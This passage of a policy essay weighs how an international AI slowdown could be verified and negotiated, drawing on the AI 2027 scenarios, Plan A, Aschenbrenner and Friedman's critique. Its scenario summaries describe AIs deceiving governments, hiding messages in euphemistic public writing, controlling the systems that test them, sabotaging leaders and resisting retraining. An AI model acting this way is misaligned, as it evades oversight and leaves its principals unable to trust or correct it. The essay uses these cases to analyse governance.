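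Plan A's approach to algorithms is very different from MIRI's. The AI Futures Project calls for "total research transparency", under which companies would publish essentially everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep customers' conversations private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A government would no longer need a spy or a whistleblower to learn that a declared company had discovered a much better algorithm.

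Publication also gives those algorithms to anyone with hidden chips. A covert project could use all the public research while revealing none of its own, so its only serious disadvantage would be its lack of compute. Kokotajlo argues that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which is plausible while the open projects are advancing quickly. But under Plan A the open projects stop for several years in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts, giving a covert project time to catch up and go further.

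Alexander therefore gives the hidden 1.5% as one reason the pause can't last forever. Another is that chips and algorithms keep improving. He thinks that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computers a university owns, agreements between countries that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide enough hardware. Yet Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The two positions are compatible only if the parties keep finding hidden chips, or if their own AI systems can protect them from whatever a covert project builds. Otherwise, undeclared projects become more dangerous the longer the pause lasts, even though it makes the declared projects safer.

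### Inspectors inside the companies

Governments may be able to monitor a slowdown without waiting for special hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they could do this by putting human inspectors inside AI companies. The companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so they could let inspectors read those logs and internal messages. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. They could also question employees and examine the hardware, as regulators do at banks and nuclear power plants.

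The hardest problem with declared data centres is inferring the purpose of a computation from the chips, and inspectors who can read engineers' plans and messages don't have to do that. AI Frontiers acknowledges the worry that a determined government could fake what its chips appear to be doing, but argues that it distracts from how much inspectors could learn by simpler means. Inspectors in a company can't find a secret site elsewhere unless the company's staff or records lead them there. They would also learn the company's research secrets. Plan A avoids that problem by making the research public, but it would remain under a more modest agreement in which each country kept its methods secret.

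When METR assessed Anthropic with the company's cooperation, it couldn't rule out that the pace of progress was as low as 1.3 times its earlier level or as high as 3 times. If a treaty required a company to slow from twice the old pace to one and a half times, an assessment like this could not confirm that it had complied. Inspectors could more easily check rules about specific actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or giving a model access to research code. Such rules might not produce the intended pace, but the parties would at least know whether everyone had followed them.

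Outside evaluators may soon have a more regular presence at AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. METR's assessment of Anthropic began a month before that commitment and ended in October, so it is a precedent for embedding evaluators but doesn't show that either company has kept its promise.

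Embedded evaluators could catch a breach of a company's own commitments much sooner than outsiders who wait for an announcement. They would be less useful to a rival government, because Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that works in an American company by invitation, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese equivalent. For an international agreement, each country would need inspectors of its own choosing, with a right of entry that the company couldn't withdraw. The evaluators' experience could still show which records are informative and how long it takes to understand them.

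### Deciding what the evidence means

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers Plan A's system unusually rigorous about things that can be counted. Plan A describes a hypothetical covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail. The post's objection is that "evidence must still pass through people". Someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the compute records is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project, and the people in charge can explain away a warning they don't want to believe.

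The objection is strong because real breaches should be rare. Suppose that inspectors check 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. Their test detects a real breach 90% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest site 1% of the time. They should expect about ten false alarms and probably one true one, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Officials who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be right, but they would eventually miss a breach that mattered. Treating every alarm as proof of cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

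A second, independent test helps a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and inspectors apply it to every site the first one flagged, about 89% of the sites that fail both are breaking the rules. This is the best argument for combining inspectors, hardware and whistleblowers instead of relying on whichever method seems most accurate. The benefit shrinks if the tests share a weakness, as they did when DeepCent-2 controlled the security of the computers testing it.

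Plan A's openness also partly answers the objection. OpenBrain's committee could keep its evidence about Agent-4 to itself. Under Plan A, several governments, rival companies and independent researchers would see the same records, so it would be harder for all of them to ignore a serious warning. They could still disagree about it, especially if some benefited from the agreement and others wanted an excuse to leave.

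The parties could avoid some disputes by agreeing beforehand on what happens after an alarm. The short-notice inspections in MIRI's draft could be that response. If an unexplained discrepancy automatically gave inspectors the right to enter a site within days, no party would have to accuse another of cheating before finding out more.

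## Whether rivals could agree to slow down

Inspections are useful only if the rivals sign an agreement. In both branches of AI 2027, the United States and China eventually sign one, but only after each has a superintelligence to negotiate for it. Human negotiators have earlier chances to make a deal but never reach one.

### The deals that fail in AI 2027

| Date | Branch | Chance of a deal | Who is ahead | Result |
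|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Both | China approaches American diplomats about arms control | America, by two months | The approach leads nowhere |
| October 2027 | Both | China joins international summits that demand a pause | America, by two months | OpenBrain's executives call a treaty extreme and unlikely |
| November 2027 | Race | China offers major concessions for a pause | America, by three months | The President refuses |
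| December 2027 | Slowdown | China wants both countries to slow down | Level in AI, but OpenBrain has five times the compute | The talks produce nothing |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | OpenBrain's AI suggests a compromise | America, narrowly | The President decides to win outright |
| June 2028 | Slowdown | The two countries hold a summit | America | The talks stall over whether China's AI is aligned |

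In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American diplomats are already considering in August what a treaty might cover. They ask whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to undermine deterrence, and whether they could halt research together if someone found an AI going rogue. Past nuclear treaties give the diplomats a starting point. But the US government prefers to lengthen its lead, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China has more reason to want a treaty, since it has far less compute.

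In the race branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's leader makes his November offer because he understands that advanced AI could let the United States overthrow his government, and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. The President badly misjudges what winning would bring because Agent-5 is hiding the evidence that would have alarmed him.

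In the slowdown branch, December should be a better time for a deal because OpenBrain has already lost its lead and has less to give up. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research into one project, and creating an international regulator like the one for nuclear energy. The AI Futures Project describes the obstacle as mainly political, caused by pride and distrust. OpenBrain's extra compute makes a deal harder because America can expect its position to improve if it waits, while China expects its own to worsen and considers going to war over it.

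By February, Safer-3 can advise the President on strategy. It describes three options: hold back and let China overtake, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that a deal could slow the spread of AI through society, favour peaceful uses over weapons, and allow more time to reduce the risk of losing control of later models. The President chooses to race. He hopes China won't go to war, and that if it does, he can still make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

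In most of these cases, the trailing country wants an agreement, but the leading country sees little reason to give up its advantage. Fear of misalignment could change this, because a lead is worth much less to a government that expects to lose control of its own AI, but the American leaders are never frightened enough for that to happen. This sequence is the authors' judgement about how governments would behave, and a president who took the October memo more seriously might have answered China's offer differently.

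### What makes the late treaty possible

The treaty of July 2028 begins when DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, betrays its government by secretly contacting Safer-4 and admitting that it doesn't care about China. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it could hide the message in its public writing, using euphemisms that only another superintelligence would understand.

The two AIs divide the resources of space roughly according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. In exchange for a few percent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one friendly to America. They then write a public treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth about the whole deal, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

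The two countries' AIs don't trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 puts enforcement above any later order and resists retraining. The two countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Human governments have no comparable way to guarantee an agreement, because a president can abandon one that the previous president promised to keep.

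Even a partial replacement discourages cheating. In the AI Futures Project's example, a country that breaks the treaty when the work is 30% complete has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Replacing the most important chips first deters cheating even earlier.

Rivals can't yet enforce an agreement by building AIs that follow it, because nobody can reliably give an AI a chosen goal. The AI Futures Project thinks this will be easy once people can align a superintelligence, since a method that makes an AI follow its developer's specification could also make it follow a treaty. If so, the best enforcement tool will arrive only after the most dangerous part of the race, and an agreement to slow that part down will have to work without it.

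By July, the public wants a deal, many people are uneasy about the speed of progress, and both governments now rely on AI advisers that argue very persuasively for the treaty. China's leaders agree because their adviser is deceiving them. In about 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the leaders' attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup removes the leaders from power.

The White House knows that DeepCent-2 has betrayed China, but would struggle to prove it even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider whether American officials could testify to the betrayal under an AI lie detector. China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AI, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage one built in China. The treaty succeeds partly because China doesn't know what it is agreeing to, so the treaty's success is poor evidence that two wary governments could reach a fair agreement.

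The treaty in the race branch uses the same device, but no AI at the table is working for people.

| | Slowdown branch | Race branch |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | July 2028 | 2029 |
| Negotiators | Safer-4 (aligned) and DeepCent-2 (misaligned) | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 (both misaligned) |
| What the public hears | A lasting peace between the two countries | An end to the arms race, with AI that serves everyone |
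| What the AIs agree | To divide space between them, with Earth left to Safer-4 | To combine their own goals in one successor |
| Who is deceived | China's government | Both governments |
| Result | A world government under American control | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 |

In the race branch, the AIs spend 2028 persuading both governments to arm, so they also help create the danger that the treaty removes.

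*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the later scenario in which Agent-4 escapes, also has a treaty enforced by a Consensus-1. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, Consensus-1 would limit Agent-4 to 25% of the resources of space and the Chinese AI to 50%, with a robot police force to deal with violations. In all three stories, AIs can bind each other to a bargain, but people benefit only as far as one of the AIs wants them to or has to let them.

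### Why Aschenbrenner expected arms control to fail

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as unworkable. He argued that any government that took the risks of superintelligence seriously would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Both sides would then be tempted to race ahead in secret, and each would fear that the other was already doing so.

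Aschenbrenner compared an agreement to hold back superintelligence with nuclear arms control. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. A country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained very little, so the agreement was stable. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild a few could have threatened the other with destruction. He thought an agreement on superintelligence would be more like total disarmament, because even a small lead gained by breaking it could be decisive.

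A simple condition shows how this argument works. It is an illustration, not a formula from Aschenbrenner or the AI Futures Project. Let *d* be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time to respond, *G* the gain from cheating undetected, and *P* the loss from being caught. A country that cares only about its expected gain complies if

(1 − *d*)*G* < *dP*, which is the same as *d* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

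With *G* = 10 and *P* = 5, the chance of detection must be above two thirds.

| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | Loss if caught (*P*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence belongs near the bottom of the table. If cheating can win control of the future, the other side has to be almost certain of catching it. A country also has to discover its rival's secret project before the rival builds superintelligence, because afterward it may no longer be able to impose any loss.

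The condition leaves out fear, which makes agreements more fragile. A government that would never cheat for its own advantage might still start a secret project because it suspected its rival had one. The condition also leaves out the danger of the technology itself. If a government believed a secret intelligence explosion would probably produce an AI it couldn't control, *G* would be small or even negative, and the government would have little reason to cheat even if detection were unreliable. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic than the AI Futures Project about aligning superintelligence, which helps explain why he thought the temptation to cheat would be so strong.

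Aschenbrenner proposed that America and its allies should first build a clear lead and then offer China terms. China would have a reason to accept because it would know it couldn't win. In return for common safety rules and controls on the spread of superintelligence, the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He also wanted the offer to discourage China from attacking Western projects in desperation.

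In the race branch, China makes its offer in November 2027, at about the point Aschenbrenner was waiting for, and the President turns it down. A clear lead may make the weaker side willing to accept terms, but it also makes the stronger side less interested in offering them. Aschenbrenner's plan needs the leading country to have a government willing to stop short of total victory and to have its AI under control by the time it makes the offer.

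The promise of non-interference has a similar problem. China would have to believe that a country with overwhelming power would keep its word for decades, and in the slowdown branch that country breaks its word.

### The deal in Plan A

Plan A puts the agreement in 2029, before either the US or China has fully automated AI research. In Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it has no control over the situation, but its analysts keep warning that slowing down alone would let China overtake the US. The President therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China accepts.

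Alexander acknowledges the weak point, which is that the authors made America wise and far-sighted because the story needed it. But they required every other country to behave believably, including by trying to thwart America when that served the country's own interest. They thought it plausible that China would agree because its leaders would share American worries about social disruption and extinction, and because China would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

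The deal rests on joint control of AI chips, public research and a managed pace of development. Each government regulates its own companies, with no single global regulator, and the agreement eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. If the deal breaks down, the two countries can each destroy the other's new data centres.

The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement for destroying data centres "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives two ways to set this up. Each country could hold a switch that disables its rival's new chips, or the countries could build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Mongolia borders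 China and Canada borders the United States, so each country could destroy its rival's data centres without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory.

Plan A is meant to change all three quantities in the compliance condition. Inspections raise the chance of detection. Public research lowers the gain from cheating, because a secret project would compete with open ones that are also advancing. The threat to data centres raises the loss, because a country caught cheating would lose the chips it had added since the deal. If these measures reduced *G* to 10 and raised *P* to 20, inspectors would need to catch only a third of violations in time. Aschenbrenner's objection would then be much weaker, though nobody can measure *G* or *P* in advance.

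The arrangement can't fully restore the situation of 2029. Destroying chips doesn't erase what researchers have learned, and under Plan A they have published it. Even three years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's normal rate would make the older chips about 30 times as productive. If the deal collapsed in its later years, both countries could restart the race much closer to superintelligence than they were when they left it. They might also understand alignment much better, which is the main reason for making the deal.

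### How likely the deal is, and how long it might last

The AI Futures Project's announcement calls the plan only "plausible enough to aim for". *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique by Dave Friedman, reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. According to Friedman, they also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

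If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance over ten years would mean about 6% a year. An agreement signed in 2029 would then have slightly less than an even chance of surviving until 2040. In practice, the risk would probably vary, rising when a new leader took office, a military crisis began or one country made an unexpected breakthrough.

Alexander takes his examples from nuclear arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian warheads for a few decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that the parties to a slowdown should decide early what they want to achieve with the time they gain, and achieve it within a decade or two.

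The international agreement would also have to survive enormous social change. Rodriguez and Cox report that even under Plan A, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments might keep public support by sharing the new wealth, but voters who lost their jobs under the agreement could also turn against it.

A plan can be worth pursuing even if its chance of success is low. The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four others, B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, used the letters A to D in an earlier post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). The definitions below follow that post, except for Plan S.

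| Plan | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows a long slowdown | The United States and its rivals |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work | The US government |
| C | The leading company spends most of its own lead, a matter of months, on safety | One company |
| D | A small group of worried employees does what it can while the company races | A few dozen people at most |
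| S | AI development shuts down, for example because governments dismantle the chip supply chain | Governments willing to bear a much larger economic cost |

AI 2027's slowdown branch begins much like Plan C and moves towards Plan B when the government gives OpenBrain its competitors' compute. Plans B, C and D are easier to begin because they don't require China's consent. But China keeps working, so the time they gain can't be much longer than America's lead. Plan S gains more time, but it also makes a hidden project more valuable, because no open project would be advancing alongside it.

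Plan A and Plan B also partly conflict. Export controls that lengthen America's lead are useful without a deal, and could give China a reason to negotiate. But they could also convince China that the United States would use any agreement to hold it back. A government that wants to keep both options open has to show that it would lift the controls in return for real limits on AI.

### Terms that both governments could accept

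Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI, but he objects that a shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who sees frontier research or who inspects data centres with military links. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. Better monitoring can't solve this, because it only lets each side check whether the other is keeping terms both have already accepted.

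The best reply is that the United States isn't certain to win, and if racing carries a large risk of catastrophe, a tie could be worth more to it than its present lead. Suppose that both governments think America has an 80% chance of winning the race if no catastrophe happens, that the winner gets all the influence over the future, and that a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. America then accepts a deal if the deal gives it a share of influence greater than 80% times the chance that a race would avoid catastrophe. China accepts if its share is greater than 20% times that same chance.

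| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Smallest share America would accept | Largest American share China would accept | Would both accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | No |
| 20% | 64% | 84% | No |
| 40% | 48% | 88% | Yes |
| 60% | 32% | 92% | Yes |

An equal split becomes acceptable to America when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 37.5%. The threshold would be lower if officials considered a catastrophe much worse than losing to China, or if they were less confident of winning. At a 60% chance of victory, it would be about 17%.

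Part of the disagreement between Friedman and Plan A is about how dangerous the race is. The AI Futures Project expects the race to end in extinction or a permanent concentration of power, so it thinks both governments would gain a great deal from a tie. An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would reject a tie, and could be reasonable to do so given that belief. Evidence of misalignment that convinced both governments might do more for an agreement than any improvement in monitoring.

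At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the table allows a deal in which America keeps 64% to 84% of the influence. This suggests that under Plan A, America may concede more than an agreement requires. But influence is hard to divide so exactly, and a small technological lead could grow into a large one. The calculation also assumes that both governments agree about the odds. If China thought it had a 50% chance of winning while America put its own chance at 80%, no split would be acceptable to both unless both saw a substantial risk of catastrophe.

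Friedman also doubts that China's leaders would change their minds just because they came to understand superintelligence. They might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an open international system that exposed military research and limited the Communist Party. This part of his objection is harder to answer, because a government that values secrecy and control for their own sake may reject a deal even if it would be safer and richer under it.

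He has similar doubts about the American side. A president can't simply reorganise private data centres and commit the country to a deal for ten years. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but a successor could easily leave it. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also bargain for something in return, because each controls part of the chip supply chain.

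Friedman thinks the threat to data centres could make a crisis worse, because each country might strike first, or seize the other's data centres, if it expected to lose its own. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because both sides could retaliate with weapons that survived an attack. With data centres, though, striking early gains little if the rival can immediately destroy the attacker's in return, so the danger depends on whether one country could disable the other's switches or block its attack.

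Friedman recommends building arms control in small steps rather than through one grand bargain. Governments could start with crisis hotlines, notices about large AI projects, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, and limited access to declared civilian data centres. In return, America could relax some export controls in ways it could reverse. Cheating on a small step would do less harm than cheating on a grand bargain, and each success would make the next step easier to propose.

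In 2025 the CFG, a think tank in Brussels, imagined something similar in a set of scenarios for Europe. In one of them, funding for huge data centres becomes harder to find, serious incidents stay rare, and governments begin to agree on a voluntary framework for biosecurity. They agree more easily in this scenario because progress is slower and they have to commit to less.

Small steps are a more realistic start than Plan A, but they take time. If AI systems could automate AI research in 2027, governments might have only a year or two to move from a hotline to limits on training. Friedman treats Plan A as a distant endpoint, while Plan A warns that the world could reach superintelligence before getting that far. Governments can still start with Friedman's measures, since hotlines, shared tests and early inspections would also help with the larger deal.

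### Appeals and diplomacy in 2026

In 2026, some of the strongest calls for an agreement came from the companies in the lead. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. In AI 2027, by contrast, the trailing American companies push for rules to slow the leader, OpenBrain, which resists.

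Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first step, which each could take without its rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

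Support from three rival companies is more than OpenBrain ever receives, but endorsing a slower pace in general is easy. The companies would also have to decide how much each was allowed to do and what would happen to one that broke the rules. Friedman raises the same questions of distribution and enforcement about governments.

The US government's response was much more limited. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) says the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

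These measures could make companies more careful, but they don't limit the pace of development. By the compliance condition, an agreement with no penalty works only if cheating brings no gain or is certain to be detected. A company that broke the accord could still lose customers, staff or political favour, but that penalty would have to be large to outweigh a decisive lead in AI.

Trump had also said, a few days before the signing, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The President in AI 2027 has a similar attitude, though Trump was speaking before any company had an AI like Agent-4.

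He was nevertheless willing to talk to China. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

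An agreed channel for incidents is already more than the human diplomats in AI 2027 achieve, since they never agree on anything before superintelligence. It is also close to the crisis hotline that Friedman recommends as an early step. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a rogue AI for an attack by the other. It doesn't commit either country to slow down, and a government can take part without giving up any advantage.

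When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run at the end of November, no agreement required its competitors to do the same. Its 14-day wait before using new models in research is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends. The difference may reflect how much longer a company would wait if it knew its rivals were waiting too.
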